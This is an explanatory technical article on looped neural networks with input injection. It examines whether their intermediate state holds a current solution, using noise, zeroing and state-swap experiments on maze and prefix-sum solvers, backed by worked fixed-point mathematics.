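# Testing whether a looped network's intermediate state holds its current solution: noise, zeroing and feature swaps

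## Looped networks and the question of what their state holds

A looped network is a neural network that repeatedly applies one block of layers to an internal state, which is a large array of numbers. The block uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) each time. An ordinary network passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, so the number of layers limits how many steps of computation it can carry out in sequence. A looped network doesn't have this limit, because the person running it decides how many times to apply the block. Each application is called an iteration. The state passes from one iteration to the next, and the network reads its answer from the final state.

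Much of the evidence about what such states hold comes from small networks that solve mazes and toy arithmetic problems, but language models now use the design too. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained looped language models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that several research groups have released models with 1 to 3.5 billion. These models are meant to carry out intermediate reasoning steps in the state instead of writing them out as text, so following their reasoning requires knowing what the state holds.

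A natural guess is that a looped network's state holds its current best solution, which each iteration improves. To test this, researchers alter the state in the middle of a run by adding random numbers to it (noise injection), replacing it with zeros (zeroing), or replacing it with the state the network computed for a different problem (a swap). They then check whether the network recovers the right answer. How to interpret a recovery depends on the network's design and on what "holds the current solution" means.

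### A maze solver in three parts

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, built a looped maze solver and tried all three interventions on it. The network has three parts. An embedding p, a single layer, turns the instance x (the particular maze, as an image) into a starting state. The repeated block r, which has four layers, turns a state into a new state of the same shape. The output head h, three layers, turns a state into an answer. With m iterations the whole network computes

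f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x))),

where rᵐ means "apply r, m times", so that r²(s) = r(r(s)).

All the layers are convolutional, meaning that each computes its output at a given pixel from a small patch around that pixel, with the same weights everywhere in the image. The network can therefore accept mazes of any size, and its state keeps the layout of the maze, with 128 numbers at every pixel. Information travels only a few pixels per iteration, so it needs many iterations to get from one end of a long corridor to the other, which is one reason why large mazes take longer.

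In this basic form the instance enters once, through p, and from then on the block has only the state to work with. If the state loses track of a wall, the wall is gone. Bansal and colleagues therefore built a second version that supplies the instance again at every iteration. They call the change recall; the more common name is input injection. Writing φₖ for the state after k iterations, the run becomes

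φ₀ = p(x), φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x), answer = h(φₘ).

The network concatenates the image x with the state, and one extra convolutional layer maps the result back to the state's usual shape.

Input injection, which gives the block the original input at every iteration, is the design feature that matters most for the interventions. Suppose a researcher swaps in the state from maze B while the network is working on maze A. With input injection, the block still receives A at the next iteration, so the network can return to A's solution. Without it, the swap removes all information about A, and the network can at best finish solving B. Current looped language models also differ in this respect. Those of Huang and colleagues receive the input at every iteration, while others, such as Ouro and LoopUS, have what *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* calls a carry loop, in which the prompt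 enters once and only the state carries it forward.

### Prefix sums and mazes

In *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) published the two tasks used in most of the early work.

The simpler one is to compute prefix sums modulo two. The input is a string of bits, and each bit of the answer is 1 if the running total at that position is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1 0 1 1 0, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, and the answer is 1 1 0 1 1. Changing one input bit flips the answer at that position and every later one. Changing the first bit therefore flips every bit of the answer, giving 0 0 1 0 0, while changing the last bit flips only the last bit of the answer.

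The other task is to find the way through a maze. The instance is an image with black walls, white corridors, a red start and a green end, and exactly one path joins the two. The answer is a second image of the same size that marks each pixel as on the path or off it. Here is a maze of 5×5 cells, with # for a wall, S for the start and E for the end, and its solution beside it:

```
S . . # .        1 1 1 0 0
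# # . # .        0 0 1 0 0
. . . . .        0 0 1 1 1
. # # # .        0 0 0 0 1
. # E . .        0 0 1 1 1
```

Six open cells lie off the path, in two dead-end branches. Maze sizes in the literature count cells the same way, including both the junctions and the passages or walls between them, so a 9×9 maze has only five junctions to a side and a 59×59 maze has thirty.

In both tasks an answer can be partly right, so "the current solution" has a definite meaning. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues took looped networks without input injection and applied the output head after each iteration, not just the last. On prefix sums, the early bits settled first and the last ones only in the final iterations, much as they would for a person working from left to right. On one maze, the output at the fourth iteration showed two routes leading away from the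 red square, and by the seventh only the correct path remained.

### Running for longer, and overthinking

Researchers built such networks so that they could train on small problems and then solve large ones by running more iterations, with no further training. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that this works over a modest range. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 90% of longer strings when given extra iterations. Maze solvers trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of 13×13 mazes in 20 iterations, and more than 70% with five more.

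The improvement did not last. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, a maze solver reached the correct answer, kept it for two iterations, and then got a few pixels wrong. They named this decay overthinking and found it throughout the networks without input injection, where accuracy rises to a peak as iterations accumulate and then falls, in some cases to zero. They attribute it to the block being imperfectly trained, so that it loses or distorts a little information on each pass. Over hundreds of passes the losses add up, and without a fresh copy of the instance the network cannot recover the lost information.

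Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives a mathematical reason why better training would not solve the problem. A looped network can run indefinitely without decay if it settles at a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. Labovich proves that without input injection, for almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points form a countable set of isolated states determined by the weights alone. The instance can then affect only which of these states a run reaches. In Labovich's experiments, with small networks built from transformer layers (the kind in most language models), no configuration without input injection solved a single 512-bit prefix sum. Input injection removes this restriction but does not alone guarantee a stable fixed point. Huang and colleagues write that how far language models should aim for fixed points "remains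 contested". Some developers train for them and loop many times, while others keep the number of loops small and fixed.

Overthinking also complicates the interventions. If a network stops giving right answers 50 iterations after a researcher disturbs its state, the disturbance may have caused the failure, or the network may have been about to fail anyway. Only a comparison with an undisturbed run of the same length can show which happened.

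### Training from a half-finished state

Besides input injection, Bansal and colleagues changed the training. The usual method runs the network for a fixed number of iterations m (30 in their main experiments), compares its answer with the correct one, and adjusts the weights. A network trained this way can learn a routine of exactly 30 steps that does different things at different steps, and such a routine has no sensible way to continue at step 31.

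Their alternative starts from the middle. For each batch of training problems the procedure picks a random number n, from 0 to m − 1, and runs the network for n iterations without recording anything for learning. It takes the resulting state as if it were the beginning of a run, continues for a random number k of further iterations, with n + k at most m, and adjusts the weights according to the answer at that point. The full measure of error, L, mixes this with the ordinary one:

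L = (1 − α) · L(full run) + α · L(restarted run).

The best weight α varied by task, from 0.01 for mazes to 1 for prefix sums, where the ordinary term drops out. The network cannot use the iteration count to determine how far the solution has progressed, so it has to learn a step that improves a partial solution whenever it is applied. The random starting point itself also helps. On 512-bit strings, networks with input injection reached 97% with it and 90% when n was always zero.

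This training directly rewards a network for finishing partial work and repairing errors, so some tolerance of a slightly damaged state is expected. But the partial work always comes from the network's own run on the same instance. Training never supplies a state full of zeros or one from another maze, so a network that recovers from either is doing something it was not directly trained to do.

Together, the two changes greatly extended the range. The table gives the peak accuracy Bansal and colleagues measured after training on 9×9 mazes and 32-bit strings, averaged over several networks of each kind.

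| Network | 59×59 mazes | 512-bit strings |
|---|---|---|
| Basic looped network | 0% | 0% |
| With restart training only | 0% | 11% |
| With input injection only | 83% | 96% |
| With both | 97% | 97% |

The averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their own training problems, which removed one in five of the maze solvers with input injection. On mazes, restart training also greatly reduced the wide variation in accuracy between trained networks. The best maze solvers needed nearly a thousand iterations to reach peak accuracy, over thirty times as many as in training, and maintained it afterwards. They solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

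The procedure the maze solver has learned scales very well to larger mazes, but it is not a general method for solving mazes. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, retested the network and confirmed the main result: with 3,000 iterations, it solved every test maze up to 99×99. They then moved the start away from a dead end, so that more than one corridor could lead out of it, and accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. The network also failed on mazes containing loops, and extra iterations did not help.

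### Three meanings of "encodes"

Saying that a state encodes the current solution can mean that the solution can be read from the state, that later computation uses it, or that the network checks it against the problem instance and corrects it. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Readability is the easiest to establish. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from the state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a powerful enough probe may work out the fact itself instead of finding it in the state. For example, such a probe could solve a maze from a state that held only a copy of the maze. This objection largely does not apply to the maze solver, because the network's own output head reads the state. The head's three convolutional layers can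 combine only a few neighbouring pixels, far too few to trace a long path, so when the head produces the whole path, the earlier iterations must have traced it.

Information that can be read from the state may still be unused. A state can carry what Barez and colleagues describe as leftovers from earlier processing, which play no part in later computation. For example, a prefix-sum network could write its latest answer into one part of the state for the output head, do its computation in another part, and overwrite the answer at every iteration. An observer could read the solution at each iteration, but deleting it would not affect the next one. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the state and find that later computation changes with it. If performance survives the removal of some information, that is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it,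 because the network may have a second copy or another route to the same result. Input injection always provides a possible other route, because the network can start again from x.

The claim that a network checks its solution is stronger still. Bansal and colleagues swapped states to test the hypothesis that their networks are "continually comparing their solution to the problem instance". On that view, the state is a proposed solution, and each iteration looks for conflicts with the maze and repairs them. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues for three conditions on saying that part of a network represents a property of its input: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and it can be wrong about a given input. The first two match readability and use. Checking requires more than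 the third, because a state can be wrong about its maze without anything in the network detecting the mismatch.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) found that a looped network can hold a readable intermediate solution and use it, yet do little to correct errors in it. They trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations, starting from one entity and applying each relation to the result of the last. In a network with input injection, the entity reached so far could be read without error at one fixed position, even on chains longer than any in training. When the researchers replaced the state at that position with the state from another example, the donor, the network applied its own next relation to the donor's entity. In a second network, which received its input only once, swapping a state partway along the chain changed the final answer to the one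 that followed from the donor's entity in 73% of 64 trials. Neither design corrected itself much, and local errors persisted and accumulated on long chains. Input injection therefore makes it possible for a network to check its state against the input, but does not ensure that it will. In some tasks, the networks could also use shortcuts to give the right final answer without representing every intermediate step, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the intermediate solutions can be read from the state.

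The three interventions test these meanings to different degrees. None is needed to show that a solution is readable, since the output head or a probe can do that. Zeroing mainly tests whether the network uses its state. If the network takes longer to answer after zeroing than it would have taken to finish undisturbed, the erased state was saving it computation. A full recovery shows that the network can rebuild the answer from the instance, but gives little evidence about whether it checks proposed solutions, because a blank state contains no wrong proposal to reject.

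Adding noise comes closer to testing whether the network corrects errors, because it introduces errors while leaving part of the old solution in place. But these errors are random and rarely form a plausible path through the maze. A network in which small disturbances die away will pass the test even if it never compares its current solution with anything.

A swap can provide evidence about both whether the network uses its state and whether it checks that state against the input x. The donor's state is the kind the network normally produces, and it contains a complete solution to a different instance. If the output follows the donor's solution, later computation is using the state. If the output returns to the recipient's solution, the network has corrected a specific mistake, but not necessarily by comparing the state with x. A network that keeps recomputing its answer from x while the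 old contents of the state fade would also return to the right answer.

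## What theory predicts for each intervention

The simplest looped network that recomputes its answer while its old state fades can be run by hand. Its state is a single number z, the instance is a number x, and each iteration replaces the state with the average of the two:

z → (z + x)/2.

The output head returns z unchanged. The solution is x, because x is the only state that another iteration does not change. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) uses this example with x fixed at 1 and contrasts it with a counter, z → z + 1, whose value always depends on its starting value and the number of iterations.

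Suppose the instance is 8 and the run has finished, so the state is 8 as well. Now swap in the state from a finished run on the instance 0, which is 0. The network still receives 8 at every iteration, and the state becomes

0, 4, 6, 7, 7.5, …

The error halves with each iteration. If an answer within half a unit counts as right, recovery takes four iterations. Doubling the initial error adds one more, and an initial error of 1,000 takes eleven. Recovery time therefore grows with the logarithm of the initial distance between the state and the solution.

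If the state instead stays at 8 and the instance changes to 7, the old solution is off by only 1. One iteration brings it to 7.5, which is close enough, so the network recovers four times as fast as it did from the swap. Likewise, adding noise of 2 to a finished state takes two iterations to repair. Zeroing takes four, the same as the swap, because the donor's state happened to be 0. Swapping in a donor's state can also take longer to repair than zeroing. A donor state of 100, for example, takes eight iterations.

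Noise early in a run is a weaker test of what a finished state holds than the same noise later, because there is no finished solution to damage yet. A run that starts from 0 has reached only 4 after one iteration, so it still has an error of 4. Adding or subtracting 1 at that point delays the answer by at most one iteration.

### From averaging to contractions

The same reasoning works for large states and for factors other than one half. Suppose that, for a given instance x, one iteration of the block r brings any two states s and t closer together by at least a fixed factor:

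‖r(s, x) − r(t, x)‖ ≤ q · ‖s − t‖, with q below 1.

Here ‖s − t‖ is the distance between the two states. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, s*, and that repeated application leads to it from every starting state. The speed follows from the definition. Since r(s*, x) = s*, each iteration multiplies the distance to s* by at most q. If φ₀ is the state just after an intervention, then after n iterations

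‖φₙ − s*‖ ≤ qⁿ · ‖φ₀ − s*‖.

A contraction therefore takes at most log(D/ε) / log(1/q) iterations, rounded up, to reduce an error of size D to a tolerable size ε. The bound depends on the distance between φ₀ and the solution, not on which intervention produced φ₀, so a contraction recovers from noise, zeroing and swaps.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows*, apply this argument to language models that refine a text using their latest estimate of it as input. They assume, without proving it for trained models, that the refinement is a contraction. In two existing models, they found that each round of refinement could start from zeros instead of the previous round's estimate, provided the model ran enough iterations. This matches the bound, which predicts that a better starting point reduces the number of iterations needed but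 doesn't change the result.

A network can also rely heavily on its state and still recover completely. Give the old state a weight of q in the averaging network, so that z → qz + (1 − q)x. After n iterations the state is

zₙ = qⁿz₀ + (1 − qⁿ)x.

With q = 0 the old state has no influence, so the network recovers from any change to it in one iteration. With q = 0.99 each iteration keeps 99% of the old state, and the network takes 276 iterations to repair the swap from 8 to 0. The input's share passes one half only at iteration 69, but the original state still eventually fades.

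In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) built maze and prefix-sum solvers whose block is approximately a contraction. They kept q close to 1 to slow convergence, because fast convergence would leave the convolutional layers too few iterations to gather information from distant parts of the problem. In such a network, recovery time depends on both the size of the error and how far a correction has to travel.

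### When a small change is not small

A hand-built network for prefix sums modulo two shows the effect of travel. Its state has one bit per position. At each iteration, the first bit copies its input, and every other bit becomes the sum, modulo two, of the input bit at its position and the state bit to its left.

Take the earlier example, in which flipping the first bit of 1 0 1 1 0 changes the answer from 1 1 0 1 1 to 0 0 1 0 0. Flip that bit once the run has finished, and keep iterating from the old state:

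```
old solution    1 1 0 1 1
iteration 1     0 1 0 1 1
iteration 2     0 0 0 1 1
iteration 3     0 0 1 1 1
iteration 4     0 0 1 0 1
iteration 5     0 0 1 0 0
```

The correction moves one place to the right per iteration, so recovery time falls by one iteration for each place the flipped input bit moves towards the end. Flipping the last bit would take one iteration to repair. Swapping the entire state takes at most five iterations to repair, because by then every bit depends only on the input. One flipped bit at the start can therefore take as long to repair as a complete swap. A change of instance is quick to repair only if it changes little of the solution or the correction has only a short distance to move.

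This network is not a contraction if distance means the number of wrong bits, because a single wrong bit in the state moves right one place at a time and disappears only when it passes the end of the string. The network still recovers from every possible state, so contraction is sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

For networks that vary smoothly, Labovich derives how far a stable fixed point moves when the instance changes slightly:

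ds*/dx = (I − ∂r/∂s)⁻¹ · ∂r/∂x.

The term ∂r/∂s measures how strongly one iteration responds to a change in the state, and ∂r/∂x measures how strongly it responds to a change in the input. I is the identity matrix. In the averaging network both responses are one half, which gives (1 − ½)⁻¹ · ½ = 1, so the solution moves exactly as far as the instance. If the response to the state is close to 1, the inverse can be large, so a small change in the instance can move the solution a long way.

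Some video systems make use of the fact that the solution often moves little between frames. *Representation Recycling for Streaming Video Analysis* (2022) describes a network that iterates towards a fixed point for each frame, starting from the state it reached on the previous frame. It reports that this starting state was closer to the new frame's fixed point than the state reached after eight iterations from scratch. In *DEQ-Stereo*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2026) estimate depth from pairs of video images. They also carry over the hidden state, but compute a fresh first estimate of the depth for each frame. This saves the most computation when little moves between frames. Both systems use a numerical solver whose steps are more elaborate than simply repeating the block, so their iteration counts do not apply to maze solvers.

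### Why input injection does not guarantee recovery

Trained networks need not satisfy the contraction condition. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) built a looped puzzle solver and proved that it converges if α · λ is below 1, where α is the weight on the old state and λ is the largest factor by which the layers can magnify the difference between two states. Nothing in practice guarantees this, and on some inputs they saw the state move around a small region without settling. The network z → 2x − z shows how that can happen. Its only fixed point is x, but if x = 8, swapping the state to 0 makes it alternate between 0 and 16 forever, which is a limit cycle. Movahedi and colleagues' remedy is to average each new state with the old one, which takes this example straight to 8 if the weights are equal.

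A network may also have several stable states for the same instance. Labovich's stability conditions guarantee a return only from states close enough to a fixed point, without specifying how close. Noise may leave the state near the right solution while a swap puts it near a wrong one, so a network that recovers from noise may not recover from a swap. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that swapping in a state from another puzzle could pull a Sudoku solver's answer towards that puzzle, even overwriting some of the given digits in the solver's own puzzle, which it receives throughout.

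### Swaps without input injection

Without input injection, theory settles the result of a swap before anyone runs the experiment. Let φₖᴮ be the donor's state after k iterations on instance B. Running n more iterations from that state gives

rⁿ(φₖᴮ) = φₖ₊ₙᴮ,

which is the state the donor's own run would have reached. The recipient's instance A appears nowhere in the formula, so the network does whatever it would have done on B, including failing.

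Getting the donor's answer after swapping the whole state doesn't show what the state contains. Suppose the state has two parts, a copy c of the instance and a draft answer z, and each iteration keeps c and replaces z with (z + c)/2. Swapping both parts leads to the donor's answer. So does swapping the state of the network z → z, which holds a finished solution and never changes it. To distinguish a stored solution from a stored copy, a researcher has to swap only part of the state. In the two-part network, replacing only the draft still leads to the recipient's answer, while replacing only the copy leads to the donor's.

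Zeroing makes every instance continue from the same blank state, so the network must give the same answer to all of them. The effect of noise depends on the network. The network z → z never repairs it, and z → z/2 removes both the noise and the instance. Anil and colleagues point out that a network without input injection must lose its input if it reaches the same end from every start. A network that moves its state towards the nearest whole number can keep the instance and repair small amounts of noise without access to the input. If the state was 8 before the noise, the network returns 8.3 to 8 but takes 8.7 to 9. The whole numbers correspond to the isolated fixed points in Labovich's theorem.

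Large networks without input injection may not achieve even that compromise. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined untrained 12-layer networks built like current looped language models. Without input injection, the linear part of each update left the old state at full strength, as in z → z, and every configuration was unstable. Adding injection stabilised most configurations, but not those that arrange their normalisation layers (which rescale the state) as the Ouro models do.

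The predicted effect of an intervention can depend on when it is made. The puzzle solver in *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) receives the puzzle for a first group of iterations and zeros afterwards. If the state is swapped in the first phase, the recipient's puzzle still has time to correct it, whereas a swap in the second phase continues the donor's run. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* points out that in language models where the prompt enters only once, the starting state is the embedded prompt, so damaging that state damages the question.

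### Four hypotheses compared

The more informative experiments therefore use networks with input injection. Bansal and colleagues considered three things the state might hold: a solution that the network keeps comparing with the instance, a count of the iterations so far, or a feature that appears late in a run and stops further changes. Two rival accounts are that the state holds a copy of the instance that the network works from, and that any disturbance makes the network start afresh. The table gives the predictions for an intervention on a finished run, where the donor is also a finished run.

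| Hypothesis | Noise | Zeroing | Swap | Small change of instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution checked against the input | Recovers, sooner if the damage is slight | Recovers in about the time of a fresh run | Recovers, in a time that depends on how the two solutions differ | Recovers quickly if little of the solution changes |
| Copy of the instance | Solves a damaged copy | Has no instance to solve | Keeps the donor's answer | Keeps the old answer |
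| Step count or stop signal | Leaves errors in place if the signal survives | Starts again and recovers | Keeps the donor's answer | Keeps the old answer |
| Fresh start after any disturbance | Recovers in the time of a fresh run | Recovers in the time of a fresh run | Recovers in the time of a fresh run | Recovers in the time of a fresh run |

The predictions for a copy of the input assume that the network does not refresh it. If each iteration overwrites the copy with the current input, the network recovers in all four cases, but it needs about as long as a fresh run each time because it has no draft solution to build on. Real states may also combine these contents, for example a solution and a stop signal.

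Zeroing separates the hypotheses poorly, because a network would recover from it whether it used a checked solution, used a stop signal or restarted from scratch. Swaps and changes of instance are better tests. If a network returns to the recipient's answer after a swap, it cannot be relying on an unrefreshed copy, or on a stop signal that would have come with the donor's finished state. The two remaining hypotheses, a checked solution and a restart, differ only in how long recovery takes. After a swap, even a restart would require some comparison with the input, because the donor's finished state is an ordinary one and only the instance shows that it is in the wrong run. Noise or a blank state, by contrast, can look abnormal without that comparison.

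The averaging network matches the predictions for a checked solution in every column, yet it is unclear whether it checks anything. Its rule can be written in two ways:

z/2 + x/2 = z + (x − z)/2.

The left side describes the old state fading as a fresh answer replaces it, while the right side describes the network measuring the mismatch between its state and the input and removing half of it. The arithmetic is identical, so no experiment on the network's behaviour could favour one description over the other. Recovery alone shows only that the input outweighs the state after enough iterations.

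Showing what the state contains requires other evidence, such as the answer the output head gives immediately after a swap, before another iteration. If this answer is a complete path through the donor's maze, the state held the donor's solution and not just a copy of the maze, because the head is too shallow to find the path itself. The answers over the next few iterations can show whether the network edits that path piece by piece or discards it and builds a new one.

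The other source of evidence is recovery time. If the network needs fewer iterations than a fresh run on the same instance when it starts from a mostly correct state, and more when it starts from a badly wrong one, the old contents are influencing the later computation. To test whether this influence depends on the solution and not just on the size of the disturbance, a researcher can compare states that are equally far from the right one but contain different amounts of the correct path.

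## Noise, zeroing and swapping in maze and prefix-sum networks

Bansal and colleagues first tried these interventions in 2022 on their own maze and prefix-sum networks. They wanted to know how much damage to its state a network with input injection could tolerate, and why its answer stopped changing once the maze was solved.

They made five kinds of change:

| Change | Task | When |
|---|---|---|
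| Add random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the state | Mazes and prefix sums | After the first iteration |
| Replace the state with zeros | Mazes and prefix sums | At the first iteration for prefix sums; unclear for mazes |
| Replace the state with one from 50 iterations on another maze | Mazes | After 50 iterations |
| Move the end of the maze two steps closer to the start | Mazes | After 50 iterations |
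| Flip one bit of the input | 48-bit prefix sums | After 50 iterations |

The first three tests change only the state, while the other two change only the instance that input injection supplies from then on. Every test used problems larger than those in training. The noise went into the state before the network combined that state with the clean maze image.

### Results on 13×13 mazes

For the first three changes, Bansal and colleagues report the average number of iterations needed to solve a 13×13 maze and, in parentheses, the highest accuracy reached at any iteration. Networks that solved no mazes have no average.

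| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeroing | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic looped network | 27.68 (87%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| With restart training only | 16.87 (95%) | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| With input injection only | 23.54 (100%) | 35.70 (100%) | 35.04 (96%) | 33.92 (97%) |
| With both | 22.10 (100%) | 25.10 (100%) | 22.48 (100%) | 28.79 (100%) |

Only the networks with input injection recovered, and they did so from every perturbation. Restart training did not help the others recover, although it produced the fastest solver in the table when no perturbation was applied. On prefix sums, for which Bansal and colleagues published curves but no table, networks with input injection also withstood noise and zeroing.

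The two decimal places suggest more precision than the experiment supports. The table gives no spread, number of mazes or number of networks. Bansal and colleagues describe the networks they used as "representative", so a row may describe a single network. The figures for restart training alone fit that reading, because the network in the table solved 95% of undisturbed mazes, while networks of its kind average 86% elsewhere in the paper. *Deep Thinking Systems*, the doctoral dissertation of co-author Schwarzschild (2023), reprints the table unchanged. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, because they do not depend on which network represented each kind. Even within a row, a gap of one or two iterations means little.

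McLeish and Tran-Thanh (2023) independently replicated the original paper in *[Re] End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and confirmed its main claims. The code for the interventions was not available, so they wrote their own, and the original team's repository, *deep thinking* (2022), now directs readers to it for these experiments. They report results identical to the originals "apart from perturbation testing", which they analysed further. The exact recovery times are therefore less well confirmed than the accuracy figures in the rest of the original paper.

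### What the zeros in the table mean

Networks without input injection were certain to fail after zeroing or a swap, because both interventions remove the recipient's maze. Their results in these two columns therefore reflect how the networks are built, not what they learned.

These networks did not learn to clean up a noisy state, at least for noise of this size, although a network could have. It is hard to judge how severe the noise was because Bansal and colleagues do not report how large the numbers in the state normally are. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would swamp entries of about 0.1 but hardly affect entries of about 100.

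The scoring is also strict, since one wrong pixel counts as failure. In the format that Schwarzschild describes, each maze cell takes up 2×2 pixels and the image has a border three pixels wide, so a 13×13 maze is a 32×32 image with 1,024 pixels. An accuracy of 0% could therefore mean that the network produced nearly correct paths or meaningless patterns.

Bansal and colleagues write that after the swap, a network without input injection will "clearly" solve the donor's maze, B, rather than the recipient's maze, A. But the table reports accuracy on A, and a network that fails on A has not necessarily solved B. The network continues the donor's run, which may itself have been failing. On 13×13 mazes, networks without input injection peaked in accuracy at about iteration 40 and then declined, so some donor runs could already have been losing their answers by iteration 50. Scoring the output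 against B's solution as well would have shown whether the networks solved B.

### Three interventions, three starting states

With input injection, the next state depends only on the current state and the instance, not on the iteration count. Replacing the state with zeros therefore leads to the same subsequent run at iteration 1 as at iteration 50.

The paper is inconsistent about when the maze states were zeroed, but the discrepancy matters little. The main text and a figure caption put the zeroing after 50 iterations, when the maze was already solved, while the appendix text that explains the table puts it at the first iteration. The run after zeroing is identical in both cases, so the only uncertainty is whether the reported average includes an iteration completed before the zeroing, which would change the average by at most one.

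The swap also replaces the whole state, so the 50 iterations already spent on maze A have no effect, and the experiment is equivalent to starting maze A from the final state of a run on maze B. A few donor runs may have been unfinished, since accuracy on 13×13 mazes was still rising slowly after iteration 50. For networks with input injection, the table therefore shows how long a network takes to solve a maze from four starting states: its normal embedding, a noisy state one iteration into the run, a zeroed state, and the solution to another maze.

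The network with both input injection and restart training works almost as well from a blank state as from its normal starting state, taking 22.48 iterations instead of 22.10. The embedding contributes very little because the network can get all the information it needs from the copy of the maze it receives at each iteration. Bansal and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the zeroing test.

The network took 28.79 iterations to recover from a swap, about six more than from zeroing, so it was slower to start from a wrong solution than from none. The donor's state therefore affected the computation for some time before the network reached the right answer.

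### What recovery from a swap rules out

After the swap, the two networks with input injection reached 97% and 100% accuracy on maze A. This rules out the possibility that the intermediate state holds an unrefreshed copy of the instance, and counts against it holding a step count or stop signal, because either would have preserved the donor's answer.

The hypothesis that the network starts over after every disturbance is harder to rule out. If it simply started over, recovering from a swap would take as long as a fresh run, which is about 22 iterations for the best network. Recovery actually takes nearly 29, but the table alone can't rule out that the network spends about six iterations clearing away the donor's path before starting over.

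The remaining hypothesis, a solution that the network checks against the input, fits the best network's results well. So does an old state that simply fades. Take the averaging network from the previous section, which keeps a share q of its old state at each iteration, and suppose that finished states for different mazes are about equally large. Two such states can be at most twice as far from each other as each is from zero. To make a doubled distance cost the extra 6.31 iterations seen here, q must satisfy

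q^6.31 = ½, so q ≈ 0.90.

A network that replaced a tenth of its state at each iteration would therefore reproduce the gap between zeroing and swapping. After zeroing, it would have about 8% of the initial error left when the answer first came out right. This is conceivable because the output head only has to decide whether each pixel is on the path. If finished states are less than twice as far apart, the old state must fade more slowly and more of the error must remain. Measuring the distances between the states would test this explanation, but Bansal and colleagues do not report them.

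### Noise costs more than the work it destroys

The noise came after one iteration, when undisturbed networks with input injection still needed over 20 more on average. If the noise only erased the progress made so far, it would delay the answer by about one iteration.

The measured delays from noise were 3 iterations for the best network and about 12 for the network with only input injection, which is more than lost work can explain. The random numbers must have interfered with later iterations until the network removed them. For both networks, this took longer than restarting from zeros right after the first iteration would have.

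All three interventions slowed the network with only input injection by similar amounts, unlike the best network. It took between 33.92 and 35.70 iterations to solve a maze after any of them, compared with 23.54 undisturbed. A wrong solution slowed it no more than a blank state. This is probably because every training run started from the network's own embedding of the maze, so any other starting state was unfamiliar. Restart training, by contrast, exposes a network to starting states from throughout a run.

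In this network, the results look more like a fresh start from an unfamiliar state than the repair of a particular solution. The network also recovered less reliably, reaching 96% after zeroing and 97% after a swap. If the averages leave out the mazes it never solved, they understate the effect of both changes. The evidence that a wrong solution is worse than a blank state therefore comes from the network with restart training, and the finding may depend on that training.

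### Changing the maze or the bit string

Changing the problem instance tests the old solution more directly, because the state stays intact and most of its contents may still be right. After 50 iterations on a maze, Bansal and colleagues moved the end two steps closer to the start, so the correct path became the old one without its last two steps. They then let the network continue from its existing state.

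Both networks with input injection found the new solution within very few iterations. Starting over would have taken more than 20, whether or not the network first cleared away the old path, so this result rules out the idea that the networks start over whenever they are disturbed. It is also evidence against a stop signal, since the networks could still change their state after finishing. The part of the old path that was still correct must have saved the network most of the computation.

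This was about the easiest change possible, because the network only had to delete steps right next to the place where the image changed. Moving the end into a different branch would have required a new stretch of path, possibly far away. The experiment shows that an old solution can help the network find a new one faster when the two are nearly the same, but it doesn't show how the benefit declines as they become less similar.

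The prefix-sum test varied the size of the change. After the networks had solved a 48-bit string, Bansal and colleagues flipped one bit of the input and counted the iterations until the whole answer was right again. Recovery time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved later in the string. A network that started over would need about the same time wherever the bit was flipped.

The straight line suggests that the correction moves along the string at a constant speed, as it does in the previous section's hand-built network. The original computation also seems to run at a roughly constant speed. The network with both changes reached peak accuracy after 26 iterations on 48-bit strings and 237 on 512-bit strings, or about two positions per iteration. The network with only input injection took 46 and 466 iterations, or about one position per iteration.

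The linear decline does not show that the network compares its answer with the input, because the hand-built network produces the same line by recomputing every bit at every iteration. Single-bit flips also cannot separate the number of bits to repair from the distance the correction has to travel. Flipping bit 10 changes every bit of the answer from position 10 onwards, so the two are always equal.

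Flipping two neighbouring bits would separate them, because the second flip cancels the effect of the first on everything that follows. Take the input 1 0 1 1 0, whose answer is 1 1 0 1 1, and flip the first two bits. The new answer is 0 1 0 1 1, which differs from the old one only in the first position. Yet the hand-built network needs five iterations to reach it:

```
old solution    1 1 0 1 1
iteration 1     0 0 0 1 1
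iteration 2     0 1 1 1 1
iteration 3     0 1 0 0 1
iteration 4     0 1 0 1 0
iteration 5     0 1 0 1 1
```

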